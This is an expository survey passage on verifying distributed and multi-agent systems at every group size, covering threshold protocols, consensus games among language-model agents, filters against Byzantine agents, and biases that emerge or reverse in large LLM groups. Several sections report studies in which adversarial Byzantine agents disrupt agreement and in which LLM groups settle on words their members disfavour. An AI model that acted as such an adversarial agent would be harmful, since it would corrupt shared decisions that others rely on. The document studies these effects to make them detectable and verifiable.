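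Checking liveness is important for voting because agents that never decide also never disagree, so they would pass a check for agreement alone. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2020) describes a technique later added to ByMC for protocols that use random choices. A newer set of tools, *TACO* (2026), reimplements the existing techniques and adds extensions.

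### Verifying a protocol in pieces

Larger protocols often contain smaller ones, and a model that includes every detail soon becomes slow to check. In *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, Eichler and Jacobs (2026) verify each part separately and then replace it with a single step that all agents take together.

The test case, king consensus, contains a protocol called graded consensus, which in turn contains weak consensus. In weak consensus, every agent votes 0 or 1 and accepts a value that has at least n − t votes. If neither value has enough, the agent accepts nothing. A single step replaces weak consensus and has five possible outcomes: all agents accept 0, all accept 1, only some accept 0, only some accept 1, or none accepts anything.

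A solver then checks that the replacement allows every result the original part can produce. If it does, a proof of safety for the simplified protocol also holds for the full one. The replacement may also allow results that the original part cannot produce, so a failure reported for the simplified protocol may not be possible in the full one.

Checking the full model of king consensus took 41.39 seconds. Replacing graded consensus with an exact single-step version cut this to 1.23 seconds, and reducing the whole protocol to such steps cut it to 0.03 seconds. The two shorter times exclude the work of justifying the replacements. Adding the reported times for verifying the two smaller protocols and their replacements to the 1.23 seconds gives a total of about 6 seconds, still almost seven times faster than checking the full model.

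Even safety is undecidable in general when a system mixes ordinary moves with steps that all agents take together. It becomes decidable if the states form layers and every joint step takes all agents to a later layer, because a run can then contain only a limited number of joint steps. Eichler and Jacobs tested only this one protocol, designed the replacements by hand and did not check liveness.

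### Groups of language models that run out of time

Language models can also try to agree by talking, without a fixed protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. In each round, the agents see one another's latest proposals and reasons, make new proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two thirds vote to stop, which means 3 agents out of 4, 6 out of 8 or 11 out of 16. The result is valid if all the agents hold the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. A game still going after 50 rounds counts as a time-out.

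Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without any Byzantine agents, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B:

| Games without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |

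Most of the failures were time-outs, and groups rarely stopped with a wrong or mixed result.

The task is easy for any number of agents. They could all announce their starting numbers in the first round and then propose the smallest. Since every message arrives and no agent lies, they would all agree in the second round. The prompt's instruction was instead to look at what most of the others were proposing, which helps little at the start, when the numbers usually all differ.

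The number of games is unclear, and the strength of the evidence for a decline with size depends on it. Two models, three group sizes and two prompts make 12 combinations, so the stated 25 runs for each would give only 300 games, or 100 for each size. With that many, the evidence from the drop from 46.6% to 33.3% would be borderline. If there were 200 games for each size, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

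A time-out also doesn't prove that a group would never agree, because a liveness property has no deadline. The games measure the chance of agreement within 50 rounds, and a good result with four agents did not guarantee an equally good one with 16. Three group sizes are too few to predict the rate with 100 agents. No theorem extends the results to larger groups either, because nobody has a template that describes how these models choose their numbers.

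When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, time-outs became more common, and even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The voting rule may be part of the reason. With three Byzantine agents, the group has 11 members and needs eight votes to stop. If the Byzantine agents withhold their votes, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round, so a single honest agent that doesn't can keep the game going.

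### Stronger models and larger networks

The gap between the two Qwen models is much wider than the gap between groups of 4 and 16, so these results are weak evidence of what current frontier models would do. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including some of the strongest available in early 2025, on five coordination tasks in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the consensus task, each agent can talk only to its neighbours, and after a fixed number of rounds every agent must answer 0 or 1. None of the agents is faulty.

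Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved this task in every network. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 99% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 85% and Llama 4 Scout in 67%. These groups had only two values to choose from and did not need to agree on when to stop. They could succeed without communicating if every agent defaulted to 0. The high scores therefore don't show that the same models would do well in the game with numbers from 0 to 50.

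Tasks in which neighbours must make different choices are harder to solve by habit. When agents had to join groups so that no two neighbours shared a group, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell to 58%, and no model did better than 62%. Grötschla and colleagues report that some frontier models did well in small networks but performance began to fall as the networks grew. They also ran trials with up to 100 agents. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

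### Filters that discard extreme values

A group can also combine the models' judgement with a classical protocol. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) places a filter in front of each agent. If up to B agents may be Byzantine, the filter sorts the proposals, removes the B smallest and the B largest, and passes only the rest to the agent.

Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 25, 30 and 31, and two Byzantine agents propose 0 and 50. Removing the two lowest and two highest values leaves 22, 25 and 30. If the Byzantine agents propose 1 and 2 instead, the filter leaves 20, 22 and 25. In both cases, every remaining value lies within the range the honest agents proposed, 20 to 31.

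This is true at every group size. If a Byzantine value remains, the filter has removed B values at least as large. Together with the remaining one, that makes B + 1 values. At most B of them can be Byzantine, so at least one honest agent proposed a value at least as large. The same argument works for small values.

The filter guarantees that the honest agents converge only if they also follow a suitable rule. One such rule is to move to the midpoint between the smallest and largest remaining values. We can prove that this works for every group of N agents with N ≥ 3B + 1:

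1. There are at least 2B + 1 honest agents. Call the (B + 1)th smallest honest value m. At least B other honest values are no larger than m, and at least B are no smaller.
2. After filtering, the smallest value that any honest agent sees is therefore at most m, and the largest is at least m. Both lie within the honest range.
3. Every midpoint is therefore at least halfway from the lowest honest value to m, and at most halfway from m to the highest.
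4. These two limits are half as far apart as the lowest and highest honest values, so the honest range at least halves in every round.

If all honest agents start with numbers between 0 and 50, they are within 1 of each other after six rounds, since 50/2⁶ is about 0.78. The number of rounds does not depend on the size of the group.

This is approximate agreement. Anand and Pappas treat it as exact agreement because their agents use whole numbers, but rounding in every round can stop the agents from converging. Suppose three honest agents hold 24, 25 and 25 and round midpoints down. A Byzantine agent sends 24 to the first and 25 to the other two. After filtering, the first has 24 and 25 and stays at 24, while the others have only 25 and stay there. This can continue forever, even though four agents are enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent.

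### How much of the guarantee survives

In the experiments, a language model chose the next number instead of a fixed rule. Anand and Pappas used Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than Berdoz and colleagues' two. There were always 15 honest agents, joined by varying numbers of Byzantine ones that tried to pull the group towards high or low numbers. The table gives the share of groups in which all honest agents agreed, with ten trials for each entry:

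| Byzantine agents | No filter | Filter that removes six values from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

In a larger set of trials, with 30 per condition, a filter set to the true number of Byzantine agents also brought agreement to nearly 100%. Without a filter, groups with six or nine Byzantine agents almost always failed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

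The filter seems to do more than block attacks, since it also helped when there were no Byzantine agents (first row of the table). Removing six values from each end of a list of 15 leaves only the middle three. All agents then see nearly the same few numbers, which makes it much easier for them to choose the same one.

Theory covers up to seven Byzantine agents in this setting, because 15 honest agents and 7 Byzantine ones make 22, which is just enough. The filter kept working beyond that limit. Anand and Pappas point out that the limit is for the worst possible attacker, while their attackers used extreme values that the filter easily removes. Their Byzantine agents also sent the same number to everyone. That makes agreement much easier, because all honest agents start from the same list, so any fixed rule for choosing from it would give them the same answer.

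At larger sizes, only part of the guarantee holds for language models. The filter ensures that every number an agent sees lies within the honest range, as long as there are at most B Byzantine agents. If software also rejects any answer outside the range shown, the honest agents' numbers can't leave the range they started in. But a model doesn't have to move its number towards the others, so the halving argument no longer applies and the group may never agree. The experiments suggest that this model usually does move, but they always had 15 honest agents, so they don't show how its behaviour changes with more.

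In networks where agents hear only from some of the others, the connections must meet a stricter condition in addition to N ≥ 3B + 1. Anand and Pappas tested this condition for one network by trying every division of the agents into four sets. It held for up to four Byzantine agents and failed for five. There are about 4ᴺ such divisions, so this check soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

### Answers that have no order

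The filter works only on values that can be sorted, but language models usually have to agree on answers in text. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent therefore scores its neighbours' answers. The agent discards up to F answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable agent may have.

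Lee and colleagues prove that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that scores below the lowest-scoring answer from the reliable agents. They also give a condition on the network under which filtering can't split it into isolated parts. Neither result depends on the number of agents. However, each agent scores answers with its own language model, so a convincing wrong answer can pass the filter.

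All the main tests used seven agents. In tests with six honest agents, two of which used a weaker model, and one adversary, average accuracy on common-sense questions stayed at 69.5% in a fully connected network. With an earlier method that trusts each agent's stated confidence, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%, because the adversary always claimed to be completely certain.

### Votes that agents take back

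Language models also change their answers, which is a problem for any rule that counts votes. Ruan, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, the first switches to 13, so the majority changes from 17 to 13. In their measurements, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer to 64 of 100 questions from a general knowledge test after seeing other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one.

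The changes were often improvements, and Llama's accuracy on that test rose from 43% to 79%. But they break the assumption that made voting protocols verifiable at every size, namely that the number of votes for a value never falls. If agents can withdraw votes, the count may cross a threshold and drop back below it any number of times.

Ruan and colleagues' protocol accepts an answer only after enough agents have supported it for several rounds. Their proof assumes that an agent can match a better answer when it sees one, but whether it can depends on the language model.

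Another solution is to let the models discuss the question first and then have ordinary software run the vote. Each model submits one final answer, and the software sends and counts the messages using a verified protocol. The proof covers groups of every permitted size, provided that fewer than a third of the agents are faulty and every other agent eventually submits an answer. It guarantees that the group follows the protocol, but the answer the group chooses may still be wrong.

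## Language-model agents that settle on a word, and outcomes that reverse with size

Nobody has a template for the language models that improvised in the voting games, but researchers can measure one in a simpler game. If an agent remembers only its last few meetings, it can be in only finitely many situations, and researchers can test what the model does in each. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used such a game to simulate groups of many sizes. They found that a group can settle on the opposite of what its members prefer individually, sometimes only above a certain size.

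### A language model as a finite random machine

At each step of the game, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists the words that it and its partners chose in its last five meetings. The prompt does not mention a group, so the agents are not told to find a common word. A round has as many meetings as there are agents. A run ends when at least 98% of the meetings in the last three rounds were matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

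A remembered meeting has four possible records, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. An agent that remembers h meetings can therefore have 4ʰ different memories. Agents start with an empty memory and keep at most five meetings, so the total is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365.

For each of these memories, Flint and colleagues gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the scores it assigned to the two words as the next piece of text. They converted the scores into probabilities with a standard formula and stored them in a table. The simulated agents then drew their words according to these probabilities, which takes much less computation than calling the model at every meeting.

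This makes each agent a finite state machine with 1,365 states and random moves. The groups form a parameterised system, much like the rendezvous systems described earlier but with probabilities. Every agent runs the same template, whatever the size of the group.

The study's preprint (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title, describes two checks of this method. The first used Microsoft's Phi-4 with a memory of three meetings. The model generated 1,000 ordinary answers for each of the 64 possible full memories, and the answer frequencies differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four of those memories. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three such differences.

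The second check compared whole runs for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results matched closely. However, each point had only 20 or 50 direct runs, compared with 1,000 simulated ones. With 20 runs, a measured share near one half is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the check could have missed moderate errors. For the largest groups, direct runs require too much computation, so the findings depend on the stored table alone.

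### Biases that grow, appear or reverse

Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven word pairs, which they chose because earlier research had found them sensitive to bias. They compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word on which groups of 24 agents settled. The group's choice departed from the individual one in three ways:

- **Amplification.** GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on it more often than the individual preference would suggest.
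- **Creation.** The same two models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups mostly settled on "gay".

The word a group settled on also depended on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had almost the same tendencies, but groups of Phi-4 and Qwen agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

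Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, meaning that the group settles on something different from what its agents choose alone. They make no claim about human values.

The effects depend on size. For each model and word pair, one word becomes more and more likely to win as the group grows. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose as follows:

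| Agents | Runs that ended on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The group size at which every run ends on the same word varies widely. For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents were enough. For Qwen with "Black" and "White", the outcome still varied between runs in groups of up to about 10,000. According to a summary by Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, the simulations went up to a million agents.

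When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. A test with fewer agents would have suggested that groups settle on the word that individual agents prefer.

Some groups did not settle on a word within the 1,000 rounds. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young", small groups always agreed, but beyond a certain size a growing share of runs ended without agreement. Qwen showed the opposite pattern with "husband" and "wife", where a few runs with small groups ended without agreement but large groups settled reliably.

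The main pattern also appeared with other memory lengths, payoffs and temperatures (settings that control how random the model's choices are). In a richer version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that strengthened with size, but Flint and colleagues say that the reversal of outcomes with size needs more testing in that version. All four models now have successors. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other.

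### A reversal that we can work out by hand

A made-up template whose agents remember only their last meeting shows how size alone can reverse an outcome. In its first meeting, each agent says A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. In every later meeting, it says A if both agents said A in its previous meeting, and B otherwise.

Once an agent has said B, it says B forever, because none of its later meetings can be a match on A. Everyone it meets switches to B too. If the agents keep meeting at random, a single B therefore spreads to the whole group. The group settles on A only if every agent's first choice is A, which has probability 0.9ⁿ with n agents:

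| Agents | Chance that the group settles on A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

Each agent's first choice favours A by nine to one, and groups of up to six usually settle on A. In groups of seven or more, the same agents are more likely to settle on B. This happens because agents favour B after a mismatch, and larger groups are more likely to produce at least one mismatch.

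Flint and colleagues give a similar but less extreme explanation for the language models. In a small group, the first few choices can fill most agents' memories with one word, so the individual preference often decides the result. A large group stays mixed for longer, so the result depends more on how agents respond to mixed memories. The classical model of this game, in which agents have a fixed bias that doesn't depend on memory, produces only amplification.

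### An equation for infinitely large groups

To explain the results for large groups, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field equation, which replaces random events with their averages. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which this share changes. There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 states. The right side has the following parts:

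- **−xₖ** is the loss. Every meeting updates an agent's memory, so agents leave state k at a rate equal to their share. Time is scaled so that each agent has one meeting per unit of time on average.
- **xᵢ xⱼ** is the probability that an agent in a meeting has memory i and its partner has memory j. In a very large group, these are independent.
- **Pₖ(i, j)** is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. Suppose k is memory i with the record "both said short" added and, if the memory was full, the oldest record removed. Then Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i says "short" times the same probability for memory j.
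- **The two sums** add up all the ways of arriving in state k, including those in which an agent returns to the state it just left.

In the made-up template, all the equations reduce to one. Let s be the probability that a randomly chosen agent will say A in its next meeting. An agent says A again only if it and its partner have both just said A, which has probability s². So

ds/dt = −s + s².

At the start, s is 0.9 and the right side is −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09, so s falls. It keeps falling towards 0, so the equation predicts that B wins.

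A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. Here the fixed points are s = 0, where everyone says B, and s = 1, where everyone says A. The second is unstable, because even a tiny share of agents saying B will grow. For the language models, the main fixed points are also the two states of full agreement, in which every memory contains only one word. Flint and colleagues tested their stability by calculating whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks:

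| Fixed points | What very large groups do |
|---|---|
| one stable, one unstable | settle on the stable word |
| both stable | settle on one word, which depends on where the group starts |
| both unstable | stay mixed |

Llama with "straight" and "gay" belongs in the first row. In the preprint's calculation, a disturbance of agreement on "straight" grows at a rate of 0.255, while one of agreement on "gay" shrinks at a rate of 0.060. GPT-4o with "White" and "African" belongs in the second row. All agents start with empty memories, and the equation leads from that state to "African". Llama with "less" and "more" belongs in the third row, which explains why large groups failed to agree.

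The equation is a poor guide to small groups because it leaves out chance. For the made-up template, exactly 10% of first choices in the equation are B, which in a group of six would be 0.6 of an agent. There is a 53% chance that no agent in such a group starts with B, and then A wins, although the equation predicts that B wins. The equation also has no term for the number of agents, so we cannot use it to work out how large a group must be for its prediction to hold.

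### Why a limit is not a cutoff

With a cutoff, checking systems up to a finite size settles a property exactly for all larger ones, whereas a mean-field limit is only a value that groups approach as they grow. In the made-up template, the chance that A wins changes with every added agent and approaches 0 without ever reaching it.

Some statements about this template do become true at a definite size and stay true at every larger size. "B wins with a probability of at least 99.9%" is false with 65 agents and true with 66 or more. We can prove this because the probability that B does not win with n agents is exactly 0.9ⁿ. Nobody has such a formula for the language models, so Flint and colleagues found the thresholds for them by simulation. Even if 1,000 simulated runs all end on the same word, the other word could still win up to about 0.4% of the time.

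The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly 0 or 1, although a computer may round to these values. Either word can therefore win at every size, and a model checker that ignored probabilities would report the same possible outcomes for three agents and for a million. As with deadlocks among the dining philosophers, the same outcomes are possible at every size, but their probabilities change with the number of agents.

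For the same reason, no agreement is permanent. The mean-field theory assumes that an agent with only one word in memory always repeats it. But in a finite group with no time limit, agents would eventually make enough unlikely choices to move the group to the other word, though this could take an extremely long time.

### When the same law fits 20 agents and 500

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found much less change with size. Its agents choose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one random agent sees a list of all the other agents' current opinions and states which of the two it supports. The agent has no memory, even of its own previous opinion.

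Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chooses the first opinion at each value of m. With groups of 50, nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion. For example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If opinions are evenly split, an agent has a 60% chance of choosing the first. This rises to 94% if four fifths of the group support the first opinion, and falls to 12% if only one fifth do.

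The same formula describes magnets, whose behaviour physicists understand. A large group with these values that starts evenly split moves towards the first opinion. But if less than about 40% of the agents support that opinion at the start, the group gets stuck with over 96% supporting the other one, even though the agents are biased against it. When β is 2, a group can get stuck like this if the bias is below about 0.27. In the tests, more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% of those for GPT-5 mini fell in the range where this can happen.

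De Marzo and colleagues then repeated the measurements with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using three models and three opinion pairs. The formula fitted at every size. As the group grew, the majority force β stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the bias tended to shrink. They suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions reduces the influence of the model's own preference.

This is evidence that measuring small groups can predict a good deal about larger ones, at least if researchers measure each agent's rule instead of the group's final choice. In the naming game, the outcome can reverse with group size even though the rule stays the same. In the conformity study, the prompt grows with the group, so the rule could easily have changed, but it changed only gradually.

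Even a small drift can matter near a boundary. If β stays at 2 while the bias falls from 0.30 with 20 agents to 0.25 with 500, the larger group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour, but the smaller one should return to the opinion its members prefer.

Groups of different sizes can also behave differently under the same rule. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, a stuck group of 20 has about one supporter of the first opinion and escapes if chance raises that number to about eight. A stuck group of 500 has about 17 supporters and needs about 200 to escape. Chance is far less likely to produce the larger increase, so the larger group stays stuck much longer.

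The range from 20 to 500 may also be too narrow to reveal a larger change. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents that could see the whole group failed to agree once the group exceeded a certain size.

### Probability bounds for swarms of every size

Neither study provides a guarantee for every size. Formal methods can provide one for some probabilistic systems by bounding a probability. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents such a method and builds on papers they published from 2018 to 2020.

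In Lomuscio and Pirovano's models, an agent can act alone, with the environment, or together with all the other agents. Each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. A scheduler chooses the order in which agents act, which has no assigned probabilities. The goal is to find the highest probability of an event under any scheduler. The general problem is undecidable, and they knew of no cutoffs for probabilistic systems.

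Their abstraction, like the one Kouvaros used for the Alpha algorithm, records only which states the unnamed agents occupy. If one of these agents leaves a state, the abstract system can't tell whether that state is now empty. Lomuscio and Pirovano let the scheduler decide:

1. Suppose several robots are resting, and one of them leaves the nest with probability 0.5.
2. The scheduler says whether this robot is the last one resting.
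3. If it is not, "resting" stays on the list of occupied states whatever the robot does.
4. If it is, "resting" stays on the list only if the robot fails to leave.

In a real group, the number of robots determines which answer is right. The abstract scheduler can always give that answer, so it can reproduce whatever a scheduler achieves in any real group. It can also give false answers, which may raise the probability further. The highest probability in the abstract system is therefore at least as high as in every larger real group.

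This gives an upper limit on the highest probability of an event. It also gives a lower limit on the lowest probability, because an event has a probability of at least 70% exactly when its opposite has a probability of at most 30%. The procedure checks the smallest groups separately. It always halts, but it reports failure if the abstract system exceeds the proposed limit, because the excess may come only from the abstraction.

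Unlike the imitation arguments for trains and token rings, this one matches each real step with exactly one abstract step. Properties can therefore include deadlines. In one example, robots of two types leave a nest, search for food and bring it back. Robots of one type search further and find food with a probability of 30% per search, while the others find it with a probability of 15%. Lomuscio and Pirovano tested several limits on the probability that the swarm delivers any food before a deadline. The table gives the lowest limit that passed:

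| Deadline: fewer than | Probability of a delivery is at most |
|---|---|
| 4 steps | 25% |
| 6 steps | 50% |
| 8 steps | 75% |
| 10 steps | 90% |
| 16 steps | 99% |

These limits hold for every swarm size and every order of actions. The abstract system had 766,977 states and took about 255 seconds to build. Each check then took about 50 milliseconds.

A step here is one action by one robot, so a larger swarm can't take more actions before a deadline. At most 15 robots can act in fewer than 16 steps. A swarm with 15 robots of each type would therefore have exactly the same highest probability as any larger one, which makes 15 of each a cutoff for this question. The abstraction gives only a limit, but it avoids building a model of 30 robots.

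Sometimes no useful limit exists. In a probabilistic version of the earlier example with robots on a track, the robots should stop between positions 19 and 21. Each sensor's reading is off by up to two positions in either direction, with all five errors equally likely. A robot stops and signals to those without sensors when it reads 20 or more. At position 18, each sensor has a 20% chance of reading 20. If each of n robots takes one reading there, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% with one robot and 79% with seven. The abstract system gives a limit of 100%, and no smaller limit could hold for every size.

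An upper limit that holds for every number of agents must be at least as high as the true chance at any size. In the made-up template with words A and B, the chance that A wins is highest with two agents, so the lowest such limit is the two-agent value, 81%. That limit is correct but nearly useless for 100 agents, where the chance is 0.003%.

This method does not apply to the naming game itself. Its models don't include meetings between two agents, and a scheduler chooses who acts, whereas the game picks pairs at random. The probability of picking an agent in a given state depends on how many agents are in that state, and the abstraction discards those counts. The number of possible sets of occupied states would also be an obstacle, since a template with 1,365 states has more than 10⁴¹⁰ of them.

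## Agents that perceive through neural networks

A table of 1,365 rows could replace each language model in the naming game, but no table can list every reading of a camera or distance sensor. Robots often use a neural network to interpret such readings. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the methods for swarms to such agents. The extended methods can verify some properties for every group size, but only over a limited number of steps.

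### A colony that needs a guard

In their model, an agent's state has a private part, such as its health, and a percept, which its neural network produces. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses one of the actions that a programmed rule allows for its current percept.
2. All agents act at the same time.
3. Each agent's private state changes. The change depends on its own action, the environment, and which actions the group performed.
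4. Each agent's network reads the new situation and produces the next percept.

As in the collective systems described earlier, it makes no difference how many agents perform an action.

The test case is a game in which a colony needs at least one guard. Each agent has between 0 and 4 health points, starts with 3, and dies at 0. An agent loses 2 points when it guards. When it rests, it gains 1 point if somebody guards and loses 3 if nobody does. The network takes the agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, and other living agents can only rest.

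Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by trial and error in games where four agents shared it. The network is tiny, with one input and two hidden layers of four neurons each.

We can work out by hand that two agents cannot both survive three rounds, whatever the network does. Their only good start is for one to guard, which leaves them with 1 and 4 points. The agent with 4 points must guard next, which leaves both with 2. In the third round, any agent that guards dies, and if neither guards, both die.

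Three agents can take turns volunteering. Their health can go from (3, 3, 3) to (4, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2), (3, 2, 3), (1, 3, 4) and back to (2, 4, 2). If the network's output is to volunteer at 3 and 4 points, the agents can repeat the last three moves forever.

### Replacing the rest of the group with a crowd

The method uses the same coarse abstraction as for the Alpha algorithm, with a single "zero-one agent" replacing all the agents that the property does not name. For trains and swarms, this could produce false failures because the zero-one agent represents a supply of agents that never runs out. Over a limited number of rounds, a large enough real group doesn't run out either. In the guarding game, an agent has at most two choices per round, and 32 agents that start in the same state can split in half five times, leaving one agent in each group. So 32 agents can imitate the zero-one agent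 for five rounds. More agents can too, because the extra ones can copy the others.

Any failure within the step limit is therefore real for some group size and every larger size. To verify that something holds in every course of events, we need to check only the group that contains just the named agents and the abstract system, which covers all larger groups.

Some properties hold only in large enough groups. An emergence threshold is a size at and above which every group has the property, similar to the sufficient sizes for agents that meet in pairs. When a property concerns every course of events and names m agents, m + 1 is a threshold if the abstract system satisfies the property. Otherwise, no threshold exists. When a property requires only one suitable course of events, the method searches for the smallest group that can imitate the abstract system for the given number of steps. This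 search always ends, unlike the one Kouvaros used for the Alpha algorithm.

The step limit is there because verifying neural agents without one is undecidable, even when the number of agents is fixed. If the stored numbers are unbounded, even a simple network can simulate a two-counter machine. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves undecidability for agents with memory and offers partial procedures that can still settle some properties without a step limit.

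The guarding game doesn't need the limit. Five health values and three percepts give only 15 states, so a table with five rows could replace the network, and the older methods for finite collective systems would apply. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works, but it is a weak test of the motivating case, where sensors produce too many values to list.

### Three agents can survive, but no number is sure to

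The first property was that two named agents are both alive after a given number of rounds in at least one course of events. The table shows how long each check took:

| Agents | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.46 s | 5.49 s | 61.47 s |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133.28 s |
| 4 | 0.53 s | 1.19 s | 2.31 s | 4.28 s |
| 5 | 1.15 s | 3.41 s | 17.74 s | 95.83 s |
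| 6 | 5.09 s | 17.58 s | over an hour | over an hour |

For two rounds, the property holds in every group of two or more agents. For three, four and five rounds, it fails with two agents and holds with three or more, as the hand calculation suggests. The proof needs only the first two rows. Kouvaros and colleagues added the others to show how quickly direct checks become impractical.

The tool translates each question into a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A straightforward translation uses one yes-or-no variable for each hidden neuron, per agent and per round, so eight neurons, six agents and four rounds require 192.

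The second property was that the named agents survive in every possible run. It fails after one round for systems of every size, because all the volunteers may choose to rest, which drops everyone from 3 points to 0. Checks of the abstract system took from 0.66 seconds to about 37 minutes, and some timed out after an hour. The time-outs don't affect this result, since agents that die in the first round stay dead.

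The threshold of three therefore means only that a colony can survive if its members make the right choices. Forcing every volunteer to guard would not help, because all agents start in the same state. They would all guard, drop to 1 point, and die in the next round. Like the dining philosophers who all reach left, they need a way to act differently from one another.

### Controllers trained with eight agents and run with 1,024

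Neural networks can also choose the actions themselves. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, trained networks to steer drones and other vehicles to their goals without collisions. The method uses a barrier function h, which gives each agent a number based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The controller has to satisfy this condition, where α is a positive constant:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

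The closer h gets to 0, the more slowly it may fall. If it starts at h₀, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so it never becomes negative. If agents can collide only when some agent's h is negative, they never collide.

The argument works for any number of agents because each one reacts only to what is within its sensing range, and only a limited number of agents can fit there without touching. In the two-dimensional tests, the range was 0.5 and agents had to stay more than 0.1 apart, so by area fewer than 121 can fit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a barrier function that meets the condition in every possible arrangement prevents collisions in a group of any size, if all agents start in the safe region.

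Nobody has proved that the trained networks meet the condition, and Zhang and colleagues write that formally verifying this would be difficult, if not impossible. They trained the networks with eight agents, so no agent had more than seven others around it during training, but the theorem also requires the condition to hold when there are more than seven.

Everything else they report about larger groups comes from simulation. The densities below are calculated from their group sizes and the size of the space:

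| Setting | Agents | Agents per unit of area or volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 0.5 to 1 | |
| Crowded space, no obstacles | 1,024 | 4 to 16 | over 80% of agents never collided |
| More space, up to 128 obstacles | 256 or 1,024 | 0.5 to 1 | over 98% reached their goals without colliding |

The results suggest that crowding affects safety more than the number of agents does. Groups of 1,024 did well at densities close to those in training. In the crowded tests, a safety rate of 80% would mean about 200 of 1,024 agents collided. Any collision means at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed. The network may have violated the condition, an agent may have started outside the safe region, or the simulation's time steps may have been too coarse.

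Zhang and colleagues also flew up to eight real drones. Six drones exchanged places in 32 trials without a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11% per trial.

The theorem covers only safety, so it does not rule out two drones hovering in front of each other forever. Fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is deadlocks, which their controller cannot resolve. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ in a later planning system and omits obstacles from its tests of scale because of known deadlocks.

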